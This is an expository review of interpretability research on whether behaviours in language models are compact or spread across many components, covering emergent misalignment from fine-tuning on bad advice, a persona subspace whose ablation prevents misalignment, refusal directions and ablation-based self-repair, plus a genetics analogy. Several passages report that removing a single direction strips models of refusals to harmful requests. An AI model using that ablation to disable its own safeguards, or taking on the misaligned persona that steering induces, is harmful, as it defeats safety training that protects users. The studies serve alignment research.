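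Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, asked which parts of a network contribute to the shared direction. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on three kinds of bad advice and found a misalignment direction in each resulting model. Then they copied the output of one attention head at a time from each fine-tuned model into the original, and measured how far the original's activations moved towards that direction. Of 368 heads, three ranked among the top five in all the fine-tuned models. Finally, they had each fine-tuned model write answers with the outputs of its own top five heads replaced by those from the original model. As a control, they did the same with random heads from the same layers.

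| Training data | Misaligned answers, unedited | Top five heads reverted | Random heads reverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Five heads therefore carry a large share of the effect, which supports the view that a few components matter most. The same heads tend to matter whatever the training data. But none of the models returned to normal, so other components must also contribute. The rates are rough because Haseeb and Tahir used only nine prompts for this test.

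### A persona subspace that exists before fine-tuning

Researchers found most of these directions by studying models that were already misaligned, which leaves open whether fine-tuning creates the shared state or uses one that already exists. To address this, Nadaf looked for the state in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any fine-tuning.

The model first wrote a reply to a question under neutral instructions. It then read that reply after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless, and again after one that described the speaker as carefully cautious. The reply was identical both times, so the difference in activations reflected the prompt's description of the speaker. Nadaf repeated this with 12 questions in each of four domains (medicine, finance, sports and code) and kept the four directions that best captured the differences in each domain.

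The average overlap between the four domains' subspaces was 0.513, on a scale where 1 means that two subspaces coincide, compared with 0.00078 for random subspaces of the same size. A model thus represents a reckless doctor and a reckless programmer partly in the same way. About 82% of what the domains shared lay outside a subspace that Nadaf built by the same method from differences in writing style.

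To test whether misalignment depends on this persona subspace, Nadaf fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice while removing the subspace from the residual stream at three of the 48 layers. If the columns of *Q* are the subspace's directions at a given layer, the operation is

**h**′ = **h** − *QQ*ᵀ**h**,

which is the ablation of a single direction extended to as many as four. Nadaf switched it off before testing, so the results reflect what the weights had learned without access to the subspace. In a separate experiment, Nadaf left the activations alone and removed the same subspace from each update to the weights.

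| Intervention during training | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 27.7% |
| Persona subspace removed from activations | 0.0% |
| Random subspace removed from activations | 27.5% |
| None, training only two kinds of matrix | 26.7% |
| Persona subspace removed from weight updates | 26.6% |
| Weight updates confined to the persona subspace | 11.5% |

Removing the subspace from the activations prevented misalignment completely. It also did so in a model trained on extreme sports advice, and misalignment stayed close to zero when training on the financial data lasted twice as long. Adding the subspace's main direction to a model with no fine-tuning raised the share of misaligned answers from 0% to 45.4% as the strength of the addition increased, and 98% of answers remained coherent. A random direction of the same size produced no misaligned answers over the same range of strengths.

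The results for weight updates are harder to square with the rank-one example, in which the change writes directly along the direction that matters. In a deep network, it need not do so. Suppose that a change in an early layer adds *c***p** to the residual stream, and that the later layers, which we can treat as a fixed matrix *A* for small changes, turn **p** into *A***p**. The amount that arrives along a persona direction **u** is

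**u** · (*cA***p**) = *c*(*A*ᵀ**u**) · **p**.

If **p** is at right angles to **u**, removing **u** from the early layer's updates has no effect, and the later layers still produce the persona signal. Preventing this requires blocking updates along *A*ᵀ**u** instead. Removing **u** from the activations after the later layers have acted removes the signal however it arose. Nadaf gives a similar explanation, that the model reads the disposition from the persona subspace but training writes it into the weights by less direct routes. Confining the updates to the subspace still produced some misalignment, so updates along it have an effect, but training can also produce misalignment without them.

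The two sets of experiments also differ in how many kinds of matrix they trained, seven for activations and two for weight updates, so each result is comparable only with its own control.

The results are much weaker when the edit comes after training, which is the situation of developers who already have a misaligned model. Removing the subspace from the activations of a finished model eliminated 36% of its misaligned answers (95% confidence interval 17% to 52%), while removing a random subspace eliminated none. Either the trained disposition also acts through other internal states, or removing the subspace while the model runs is less thorough than training without it. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations.

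Nadaf then tried to remove the disposition from the weights of finished models in three ways, all of which failed. One edit was meant to remove a standing tendency to be reckless while keeping the ability to portray a reckless person. It reduced the ability at least as much as the tendency, although this was the least sensitive of the tests. Another edit subtracted the part of fine-tuning's change to the weights that lay in the persona subspace. That part made up 0.3% of the total change, and subtracting it did not reduce misalignment in any of the three models tested.

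The remaining edit removed the persona subspace from the matrices that write to the residual stream. To find out whether the disposition was gone or only inactive, Nadaf added the persona signal back to the activations at increasing strengths. The edited model began to favour misaligned answers at the same signal strength as the unedited one. When Nadaf repeated the original extraction on the edited model, about 97% of the resulting persona subspace lay within the space the edit was supposed to have removed.

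These failures are less informative than they look, because all three edits relied on the same poor translation of the persona subspace into weights. The directions they targeted overlapped with the misalignment direction about as much as random ones would. The changes from fine-tuning were concentrated, roughly a hundredfold, in a different set of weight directions, which Nadaf never edited after training. Nobody built an edit based on *A*ᵀ**u** or its equivalent either. Nadaf also judged the edits by the probabilities of prepared answers and did not have a judge score answers written by the edited models. The experiments do show that finding a disposition in the activations is not enough by itself to identify which weights to change.

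A serious problem with the projection's success during training is that, without the persona subspace, the model also failed to learn the risky financial advice it was being trained to give. The rate of such advice fell from 90.2% to zero. Nadaf measured this narrow behaviour with the same alignment scores as the broad misalignment, so anything that made all the answers look better would have lowered both. The projection may have removed a misaligned persona, or it may have left the model unable to play any bad character. Nadaf did not run the test that would distinguish these explanations.

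The random control also has a weakness, because it removed as many directions as removing the persona subspace did, but far less of the model's activity. A fairer control would remove other directions that carry as much activity as the persona subspace.

All of this comes from one author, one model and one method of fine-tuning. Nadaf reports a partial replication by Drake and Eberstadt, who applied the same projection to models of two other sizes, fine-tuned with a different method, and reduced misalignment in both. However, Drake and Eberstadt's *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) finds that whether fine-tuning uses the persona direction depends on the training method. When they transplanted the direction from one model to another, it produced misaligned answers only 2.83% of the time. Finding a shared internal state in one model may therefore be of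 little help in locating the same disposition in another.

### How many directions control refusal

Chat models learn to refuse harmful requests, and researchers disagree about how compact that disposition is. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues reported that it depends on a single direction. As *Minionese* (2026) summarises the work, removing the direction suppressed refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made models refuse harmless ones. Wollschläger and colleagues replied in 2025 that whole families of directions can control refusal. They describe these families as cones, in which every positive combination of a few basic directions,

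**r** = *a*₁**r**₁ + *a*₂**r**₂ + … + *a*ₖ**r**ₖ, with each *a*ᵢ ≥ 0,

has the same kind of effect. Zhao and colleagues found in the same year that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. A model that someone has tricked into complying may still represent the request as harmful.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, compared 11 kinds of refusal. Some concerned crime or hate speech, others questions too vague to answer or requests for things a chatbot cannot do. Each kind had its own direction, and the cosine similarity between two of them was typically 0.4 to 0.6. Yet adding any of the 11 had almost the same effect on how often a model refused, rightly or wrongly. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal. Using a sparse autoencoder, the researchers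 found that the different kinds of refusal shared a core of features and added others of their own, which may explain this.

Removing the direction for safety refusals largely stopped models from refusing harmful requests, but they still declined roughly 30–50% of requests that were vague, incomplete or beyond a chatbot's abilities. We would expect this if several signals feed a common decision, because strengthening any one of them is enough to trigger a refusal, even though removing it leaves the others in place. Experiments that only add directions will therefore tend to make a disposition look more compact than it is. A direction that Joad and colleagues derived from a mixture of all 11 kinds of refusal suppressed refusals more broadly, so much of the behaviour still seems to pass through shared internal states.

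*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) provides the clearest case of many components acting through a small number of dimensions. In OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, the activations at the point where the model commits to an answer vary along only about 13 to 15 effective dimensions. Many attention heads contribute to the refusal signal there. The most important head accounts for 11.7% of the heads' total contribution, the top ten for 45%, and the top 67 for 80%. The MLP layers supply another large share of what reaches this point. Although no single head determines whether the model refuses, removing one direction from the activations reduced the refusal rate on a set of harmful requests from 57.5% to zero.

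The same treatment had varying effects in other models, cutting refusals from 100% to zero in a Qwen model but only from 90% to 47.5% in Llama-3.1-8B. In the Llama model it also lowered accuracy on questions of moral judgement from 75% to about 60%, while removing random directions had almost no effect on accuracy. Refusal and moral judgement evidently share some internal mechanisms in that model, so the direction is pleiotropic. In GPT-OSS-20B, which reasons in writing before it answers, no single direction was enough. The best attempt that left the model coherent reversed 4% of its refusals.

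The effect of removing a direction also depends on the method. When Reblitz-Richardson removed OLMo's refusal direction by a different method, the model changed its decision on 50 of 100 harmful requests, but in 33 of those cases it switched from complying to refusing. A claim that one direction controls a behaviour is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the operation and the model.

The role of a shared internal state also depends on the kind of behaviour. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) finds that mistaken refusals of harmless requests vary along more dimensions than refusals of harmful ones. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) examines models that act by calling software tools. A weak signal along the refusal direction predicted unsafe calls fairly well, with scores from 0.76 to 0.86 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the direction was only partly responsible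 for whether a model acted. Removing it raised the rate of tool calls in some models and lowered it in others, by about 5 to 22 percentage points.

Training data may explain some of the differences. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) measures compactness by stable rank, which is

(*σ*₁² + *σ*₂² + … + *σ*ₙ²) / *σ*₁²,

where the *σ*'s are the strengths of the independent patterns in a set of activation changes, in descending order. If one pattern dominates, the stable rank is close to 1, and if ten are equally strong, it is 10. When the refusals in the training data nearly all began with the same words, refusal became almost one-dimensional inside the model. More varied openings could raise the stable rank and make refusal harder to remove by ablating one direction. On this evidence, a disposition is compact when its training examples push the model in one consistent way. Refusal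 training often does so because developers write or select the examples for that purpose. A disposition that a model picks up from many unrelated sources could be much less compact, even if both look equally simple in the model's answers.

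## The view that backup components keep the behaviour going

Llama-3.1-8B still refused nearly half of a set of harmful requests after its refusal direction was removed. Other components may have been producing those refusals all along, or the direction may normally have produced almost all of them and other components compensated for its removal. If such self-repair is common, a network with a few powerful components could look polygenic to anyone who removed them one at a time.

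### Redundancy, backup and proportional response

Suppose component A adds 10 to a model's logit for some answer. A logit is the raw score that the model converts into a probability. Another component, B, can hide A's effect in at least three ways.

With redundancy, B also adds 10, but a later step caps the total at 10. Removing either component leaves the total at 10, because the other still adds 10. Removing both takes the total to 0.

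With backup, component B adds nothing to the output while component A is working and adds 10 when A is removed. Removing A leaves the output unchanged because B starts adding what A used to add.

With a proportional response, B always reads A's output and subtracts 70% of it, so the two add only 3 between them. Removing A also removes B's subtraction, and the logit falls by 3. A researcher who expected a fall of 10 might conclude that something had restored the missing 7, although nothing had taken A's place. (B could also respond in the opposite direction and amplify A.)

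To eliminate the behaviour, a developer has to remove B along with A if B is a redundant copy or a backup. If B only opposes A, removing both achieves no more than removing A alone, and any behaviour that remains must come from somewhere else.

### Overdetermined and pre-empted causes

Ablation applies an old idea about causation. In the philosopher David Lewis's 1973 version, one event depends causally on another if it happens when the other does and would not have happened otherwise. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) uses a standard example to show how this test can mislead. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, each hard enough to break it. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so by this test neither rock broke it. Philosophers call this overdetermination.

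Two neurons can back each other up if they feed a third whose activation levels off as its input rises. Suppose the third neuron applies the logistic function, 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ), to an input that starts at −4, and each of the other two adds 8. Its activation is 0.018 with neither, 0.982 with one and above 0.999 with both. Ablating one therefore lowers the activation by less than 2%, while ablating both lowers it by 98%.

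Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, and Billy's passes through the space where the bottle stood. Her rock is clearly the cause, but the bottle would have broken without it. Philosophers call this pre-emption, and it corresponds to backup in neural networks. Backup components tend to compensate only partly, so ablating the main component usually does some damage, which lets researchers find that component. The backup is harder to find because ablating it has no effect while the main component is intact.

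When Mueller wrote, researchers had documented pre-emption in language models but had not yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large one. Components that push towards the same result often have additive effects, in which case ablating any one of them has a detectable effect. The six vowel neurons that Shilov and colleagues described in 2026, any five of which are enough, may be an example of overdetermination. Mueller also warns that the missed causes may not be a random sample. If networks store some kinds of behaviour more redundantly than others, ablating one component at a time will consistently miss the causes of the more redundant kinds.

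### The Hydra effect and early studies of self-repair

The first clear case came from GPT-2 small. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues traced how it completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". A few attention heads, which they called name movers, copy "Mary" to the output. When the researchers ablated these heads, others that had contributed little began copying the name too. They suspected the cause was dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and so would favour networks with backups.

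McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout. They used 1,209 factual prompts to measure each layer's direct effect, the amount its own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer. They then ablated one layer by replacing its output with its output on other prompts, and measured the direct effects again. In their examples, ablating an attention layer made a later attention layer contribute more, which they called the Hydra effect.

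Many late MLP layers had been lowering the preferred answer's logit, and after the ablation they lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, this reduced opposition and the extra support for the answer together restored about 70% of the lost logit. When the researchers ablated layer 23 of 32, nearly all the compensation came from the MLPs.

McGrath and colleagues use two toy models to show that ablating a component can leave the output unchanged for different reasons. In both, the output is *y* = *x* + *f*, *x* normally equals the input *u*, and ablation sets *x* to zero. In the first model, *f* = −*x*, so the output is always 0 and *x* never had any overall influence. In the second, *f* is 0 when *x* = *u* and equals *u* otherwise, so *f* replaces *x* after ablation and the output is still *u*.

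Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from whole layers to single attention heads and from factual prompts to ordinary text. They defined

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct word's logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the difference of 0.3 is self-repair. In several families of models, many heads in the later layers showed some self-repair on average, but it was incomplete and very noisy. For the same head, self-repair could be close to zero on one word and larger than the head's original effect on another.

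Some of it involved no reaction by any head or neuron. Before computing the logits, a model divides the residual stream by a number *S* that reflects the stream's overall size. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number, *S*′, and everything that remains counts for more. If Δ*D* is the change in the head's direct effect,

change in logit = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) × original logit + (*S*/*S*′) × Δ*D*.

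If a logit is 15, a head contributed 0.5 of it, and the ratio *S*/*S*′ is 1.02, removing the head changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51, or −0.21. The 2% difference in scale therefore offsets more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimated that normalisation made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, though they treat the figure as rough.

Rushing and Nanda traced another part of self-repair to neurons that normally oppose a head's output and oppose it less once the head is removed. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons involved changed from prompt to prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important for repairing a particular head on more than 16% of the words examined. They concluded that self-repair was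 unlikely to have one simple mechanism.

Researchers also found evidence for something closer to true backup. When they gave GPT-2's backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally receive, the backup heads started moving names. These heads can evidently do the job but usually don't, perhaps because the name movers leave a signal that it is already done.

### Varying the size of an ablation

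An ordinary ablation compares a model's behaviour with and without a component. These two measurements can't show whether another component switched on only after a certain amount of the first was lost, or responded in proportion to the loss throughout. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, therefore varied the size of the intervention. They asked four models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false counterpart that differed in one detail. In each model, one or two "core" neurons accounted for 53–57% of the total effect on the verdict.

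The researchers set a core neuron's activation to

*a*(*λ*) = *m* − (*λ*/2)Δ,

where *m* is halfway between its normal values on the two statements and Δ is its value on the partner minus its value on the statement in question. A dose of *λ* = 1 leaves the neuron as it was. At *λ* = 0 it no longer distinguishes the two statements, and at *λ* = −1 it takes the value that belongs to the partner.

At each dose, they measured how much 81 later components, mostly neurons, contributed to the correct verdict. To do this they gave each component the value it would have on the partner statement and recorded how far the model's preference for the correct verdict fell. A component that switches on after a loss should contribute a constant amount until the dose falls far enough, and then jump. One that responds in proportion should follow a line:

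contribution = *c* + *γλ*.

The slope *γ* was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 components. Ahmad and colleagues call the 52 with negative slopes counterweights, because they contribute more as the core signal weakens. The other 16 are relays, which pass the signal on. One counterweight in Gemma has a fitted slope of −0.73 and an average intercept of −0.22. It pushes against the correct verdict by about 0.95 in the normal model, but by only 0.22 when the core signal is removed. When the signal is reversed, it supports the correct verdict by 0.51. Someone who compared only the normal and ablated models would see its contribution rise by 0.73 and might mistake it for a backup that had just come into use.

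The researchers fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested them at ½ and −½. The lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variation at these intermediate doses, depending on the model. This is good evidence against a sudden switch at a common dose, but it doesn't establish that the response is exactly linear. A curve through the same three points predicted the intermediate doses better. Its squared error, relative to the noise, was about a sixth of the straight line's. Each measurement is also an average over roughly 480 to 600 pairs of statements, so it could change smoothly even if a component switched on abruptly at a different dose for each pair.

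The proportion of counterweights is weak evidence about networks in general, because Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked. This need not contradict the earlier figure of about 30%, since they measured changes in selected components rather than recovery of the final logit.

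They also tested the heads in GPT-2 small's name-moving circuit, which other researchers had chosen and labelled. They varied the signal from two name movers and measured ten heads in later layers. Seven responded linearly, all with negative slopes, and five of those seven were heads that Kevin Wang and colleagues had classed as backups. By far the strongest response came from a head that suppresses whatever word the model is about to predict. Another head's contribution first fell and then rose as the signal weakened, but its response became linear when the researchers also held the suppressing head fixed. The result is somewhat fragile, because when they left the normal signal level out of the fit, two of the ten later heads no longer had a reliable slope, and one head that the intervention could not affect appeared to have one.

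This approach also helps explain why ordinary ablations give such variable results. Rearranging the formula shows that setting the activation to any value *v* amounts to a dose of

*λ* = 2(*m* − *v*)/Δ.

Suppose a core neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Setting it to zero is a dose of −2 on the true statement, which gives the model an exaggerated signal that the statement is false. On the false statement it is a dose of +2, which exaggerates the correct signal. Neither edit simply removes the information. Replacing the activation with an average is usually better, but it can still give an extreme dose when the two normal values are close together.

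Ahmad and colleagues' evidence is too narrow to support their conclusion that self-repair is a standing response exposed by ablation, and that this one explanation covers what earlier studies saw. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes a more complicated case in Pythia-410M. As the researchers removed ten heads that retrieve information from earlier in the text, one after another, the suppression of copying faded almost to nothing, as expected if the response is proportional. The net contribution from backup heads also grew. However, when the researchers cut only the direct connections from the removed heads to selected backup heads, those backups hardly changed or contributed slightly less. They seem to have responded to the loss through other parts of the network.

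### Removing a community of attention heads

If other components can compensate for a loss, removing the whole group should do much more damage than removing only its best-known members. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) provides a test using induction, the ability to continue a pattern from earlier in the text. For example, if a passage has mentioned "Ada Lovelace", induction helps the model predict "Lovelace" the next time "Ada" appears.

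Wang grouped attention heads using only their weights. If *W* is the matrix with which one head writes to the residual stream and *R* a matrix with which a later head reads from it, their coupling is

*C* = ‖*RW*‖ / (‖*R*‖ ‖*W*‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The coupling is high when the later head reads the directions to which the earlier one writes. An algorithm then divided the most strongly coupled heads into communities, and Wang picked out the community that held most of the model's induction heads.

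To measure induction, Wang gave each model 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. GPT-2 small had an average prediction loss of 12.61 on the first block and 0.21 on the copy, a gain of 12.40. The table gives the share of this gain that disappeared when Wang fixed the outputs of various heads at their averages. The "five heads" are those whose attention most clearly followed the induction pattern. The controls are random sets of heads as large as the community. One kind has the same number of heads in each layer as the community, and the other comes entirely from outside it.

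| Model | Heads in community | Five heads | Whole community | Control matched by layer | Control from outside community |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 | 60.8% | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 | 4.7% | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 | 3.6% | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 | 63.7% | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
| Pythia-160M | 25 | 60.0% | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
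| Pythia-2.8B | 443 | 41.3% | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

A figure above 100% means that the model predicted the copy worse than the original block. The controls show that these particular heads almost certainly matter in GPT-2 small and medium. The GPT-Neo result provides almost no evidence because removing random heads was nearly as damaging, and Wang does not count it as evidence.

The 97.1% for Pythia-2.8B is hard to interpret. The community contains 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, including more than half of those in 17 layers, so a control matched by layer had to include 222 heads from the community. That control destroyed 90.5% of the gain. A control drawn from outside the community destroyed only 2.9%, but its heads were distributed differently across the layers. The community clearly contains heads that induction depends on, but the experiment doesn't show that induction depends on most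 of the 443.

A large gap between the effects of removing five heads and removing a whole community also does not prove that the rest are backups. Larger models have more heads, and the five that best fit the induction pattern may produce only a small part of the behaviour. Other members of the community may supply information that the induction heads need, so removing them would stop the behaviour even though they are not backups.

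In GPT-2 small, Wang ablated one head that passes on information about the preceding token, and the gain fell by 1.9%. Ablating the 24 community members that were neither this head nor one of the five induction heads reduced the gain by 13.5%, which was within the range of the random controls. Ablating all 25 together reduced it by 72.9%, compared with about 15% if the two effects had been independent. None of the matched random sets reduced it by more than 3.5%. Components that looked unimportant in separate tests were therefore essential when removed together. This also casts doubt on Rushing and Nanda's informal impression that models do not repair the loss of induction heads and the heads that track preceding tokens.

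Wang found no similarly small group among the neurons that write to GPT-2 small's induction heads. Ablating the 100 most strongly coupled neurons removed 0.6% of the gain, and ablating the top 1,000 removed 19.5%, compared with 0.1% for random neurons. So the ability depends on a fairly small group of heads but is spread over hundreds of neurons.

### How to tell backup from small effects

To tell these possibilities apart, a researcher has to remove A and B individually and together, and weaken A in steps while recording what B does. In the simple cases described earlier, the results would be as follows.

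| Arrangement | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Weaken A in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent small effects | Small loss | Small loss | Sum of the two losses | B's output stays the same |
| Redundancy | Little or no loss | Little or no loss | Large loss | B's output stays the same |
| Backup | Little or no loss | No loss | Large loss | B's output stays low, then jumps |
| Proportional opposition | Less than A's direct effect | Behaviour gets stronger | Same loss as removing A | B's output changes in step with A's |

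Real components may combine several of these patterns, and testing every combination is impossible. The 1,024 heads of Pythia-2.8B form 523,776 pairs, before anyone considers larger groups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) offers a shortcut. Its method removes a main set of components and then looks for others whose removal now matters more than it did before. For a single component A, this growth is

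growth = [loss(A and B) − loss(A)] − loss(B).

Growth is 0 when effects are independent, and 10 in both the redundancy and backup examples at the start of this section. The method recovered the known backup heads in GPT-2 small, and the researchers also applied it to eight models outside the GPT-2 family. They prove that measuring individual components in an intact network can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from a component that does nothing.

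However, growth alone cannot identify a backup. In the example of proportional opposition, removing A lowers the logit by 3, as does removing both A and B, but removing B alone raises it by 7. The growth is therefore 7, even though B never replaces A. The rise in the logit when only B is removed distinguishes this case from a backup.

Mueller also recommends activating a component when it would normally be inactive, to see whether the behaviour appears. Researchers can find a backup this way without first finding the component it would replace. They may also identify components that can produce a behaviour but normally never do, as may have happened with Wang and Veitch's edits for truthfulness.

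The experiments in this section test names, facts, true-or-false judgements and copying, which researchers can score from the next token. Dispositions are harder to test this way. If bad answers depend on a threshold, the count of bad answers could stay at zero through several doses of ablation and then jump. This would look like a switch even if every component responded in proportion to the dose. Graded ablation of a disposition therefore needs a continuous measure, such as the margin between prepared good and bad answers.

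## Whether small effects add up, and how many edits it takes

Suppose a disposition has no backup and is the sum of a thousand small contributions. Editing one of them would have almost no effect, but editing ten or fifty might have a substantial one. Similarly, a few well-chosen edits to a genome could in theory prevent most cases of schizophrenia, even though thousands of variants contribute to it.

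### Ten edits to a genome

Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues (2025), in *Heritable polygenic editing*, calculated how common five diseases would be among people whose genomes doctors had edited, at the embryo stage or earlier, in up to ten places associated with the disease. Nobody can safely make that many precise edits yet, but Visscher and colleagues think it might be possible in about 30 years.

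They used the liability threshold model, in which a disorder appears when a person's liability exceeds a threshold *T*. If a fraction *p*ᵢ of all copies of a stretch of DNA carry risk variant *i*, people have 2*p*ᵢ copies of the variant on average, and each copy adds *β*ᵢ to liability. Replacing every copy with the protective version therefore lowers average liability by 2*p*ᵢ*β*ᵢ. After ten such edits, the share of people who develop the disorder is

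*K*′ = 1 − Φ(*T* + 2*p*₁*β*₁ + 2*p*₂*β*₂ + … + 2*p*₁₀*β*₁₀).

The last column of the table shows the fall in average liability, in standard deviations, that each result implies.

| Disease | Prevalence without edits | Prevalence after ten edits | Fall in average liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | 1% | 0.1% | 0.76 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 5% | 0.6% | 0.87 |
| Coronary artery disease | 6% | 0.2% | 1.3 |
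| Type 2 diabetes | 10% | 0.2% | 1.6 |
| Depression | 15% | 9% | 0.3 |

Ten edits can do this much because Visscher and colleagues chose the ten with the largest expected benefit. They ranked variants by effect size multiplied by the frequency of the risk version. A rare risk variant ranks low even if its effect is large, since most people have no copy to replace. The best targets are sites where the protective version is rare, so nearly everyone has two risk copies. Type 2 diabetes and coronary artery disease have several such targets.

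Removing ten typical schizophrenia variants would have a much smaller effect. A variant with an odds ratio of 1.06 adds about 0.022 to liability per copy. If its frequency is 50%, removing it lowers average liability by 0.022, and removing ten like it reduces prevalence from 1% to about 0.55%. Removing the chosen ten lowers liability by an average of 0.076 each, about three and a half times as much.

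The reduction is smaller for depression, mainly because its strongest known variants have smaller effects, but also because its threshold is lower. Even if ten edits lowered average liability by 0.76, as they do for schizophrenia, depression would fall only from 15% to 3.6%, about a fourfold reduction, compared with tenfold for schizophrenia.

All these figures assume that the variants cause the disease, which researchers know for certain in very few cases. Some associated variants merely lie near the one responsible, and editing them would do nothing for the disease but might affect something else. Visscher and colleagues estimated the effect of such mistakes for coronary artery disease. With ten correct targets, prevalence falls by a factor of 32.2, to about 0.19%. If the two top-ranked targets are wrong, it falls by a factor of 9.5, to about 0.63%. Those two edits account for around 30%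 of the fall in liability, but without them the remaining risk more than triples.

The effect sizes may also be too large. The schizophrenia figures come from a 2014 study, and any one study tends to overestimate the effects of the variants that look strongest in it. An overestimate of 10% would leave prevalence at about 0.13% instead of 0.1%, a minor error compared with choosing the wrong variants.

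Pleiotropy is harder to quantify. Some variants that protect against one disease raise the risk of another, and a risk variant may be common because it is useful at another stage of life or in another cell type. Visscher and colleagues therefore expect the real benefits to be smaller than their model predicts. *Human embryo editing against disease is unsafe and unproven* (2025), a comment in the same issue of *Nature*, is more critical, arguing that the risks are considerable and the benefits uncertain.

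However, a deliberate edit can have a larger effect than natural variation. Gene therapy for sickle cell disease greatly raises the level of fetal haemoglobin by targeting a gene that regulates it, although the common variant at that location has a much smaller effect. An editor who understands the mechanism may therefore need fewer edits than the effects of common variants suggest.

### The average genome and the individual patient

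The fall of 0.76 in liability for schizophrenia is the difference between the threshold for a prevalence of 1%, which is 2.33, and the threshold for 0.1%, which is 3.09. Among 1,000 people with edited genomes, the edits would prevent nine cases and fail to prevent one. The other 990 people would have stayed well without the edits.

The calculation is different for one person with a high liability. Consider someone at 3.5, who has to come down by 1.17 to reach the threshold. To convert an odds ratio into liability, Visscher and colleagues use

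*β* = ln(odds ratio) × *K*(1 − *K*) / φ(*T*),

where *K* is the prevalence and φ(*T*) is the height of the bell curve at the threshold, here 0.0267. For an odds ratio of 1.06 per copy,

*β* = 0.0583 × 0.0099 / 0.0267 ≈ 0.0216.

Replacing both copies of a typical variant lowers liability by about 0.043, so this person would need about 27 such edits.

Only about one person in 4,300 has a liability of 3.5 or more. The average liability of people with schizophrenia is φ(*T*)/*K*, or 2.67, and someone at that level would need about eight typical edits. In both cases, the number of edits is tiny compared with the thousands of variants involved, because a patient only needs to get below the threshold and most of the inherited risk can remain.

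Nobody could plan treatment this way, because liability can't be observed and polygenic scores capture only a small part of it. The arithmetic also covers only edits made before the brain develops, so it gives no reason to think that changing the same variants in an adult would reverse an illness that had already begun.

### The same arithmetic in a network

In an invented example, 1,000 components each add 0.004 to the log-odds that a model gives a bad answer to some question. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, and together the components raise them from 0 to 4. If an editor removes *k* components and the effects add, the probability of a bad answer is

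*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(4 − 0.004*k*)).

| Components removed | Log-odds | Probability of a bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 98.2% |
| 1 | 3.996 | 98.2% |
| 100 | 3.6 | 97.3% |
| 500 | 2 | 88.1% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 50% |

Removing the first 500 components lowers the probability by 10 percentage points, and removing the other 500 lowers it by 38. Stopping after the first 100 would remove a tenth of the cause but barely change the model's behaviour. If the model always gives the more probable of two answers, even removing 999 components doesn't change its answer.

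Removing all the components still leaves the bad answer with a 50% probability, because they account only for the rise in its log-odds from 0 to 4. To bring the probability down to 1%, the editor would have to add something that lowers the log-odds by about another 4.6.

Fewer edits may be enough if the contributions are unequal. Suppose that 50 of the components add 0.04 each and the other 950 share the remaining 2. Removing those 50 has the same effect as removing 500 equal components did, whereas removing 50 at random typically leaves the probability near 97.8%. Contributions were also uneven in one OLMo model, where ten attention heads supplied 45% of all the heads' total contribution to the refusal signal. The number of causes is therefore a poor guide to how many edits a behaviour needs, unless the editor also knows how unequal the causes are.

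### Do genetic effects add?

These calculations assume that each edit has the same effect whatever else has changed. Researchers can test the same assumption about genetic variants by checking whether a model that allows interactions predicts people's traits better than one that only adds effects. Kelemen, Xu and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for up to 28 traits in *Performance of deep-learning-based approaches to improve polygenic scores*, using data on 125,000 UK Biobank participants. They trained neural networks to predict each trait from genetic variants, both with and without the nonlinear functions that let a network represent interactions.

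The nonlinear networks usually did slightly better than the linear ones. In the median case, they explained 6.9% more variance, or 3.8% more when the inputs also included environmental factors. But conventional additive scores outperformed both kinds of network. On genetic data alone, the nonlinear networks performed only about 93% as well as the additive scores.

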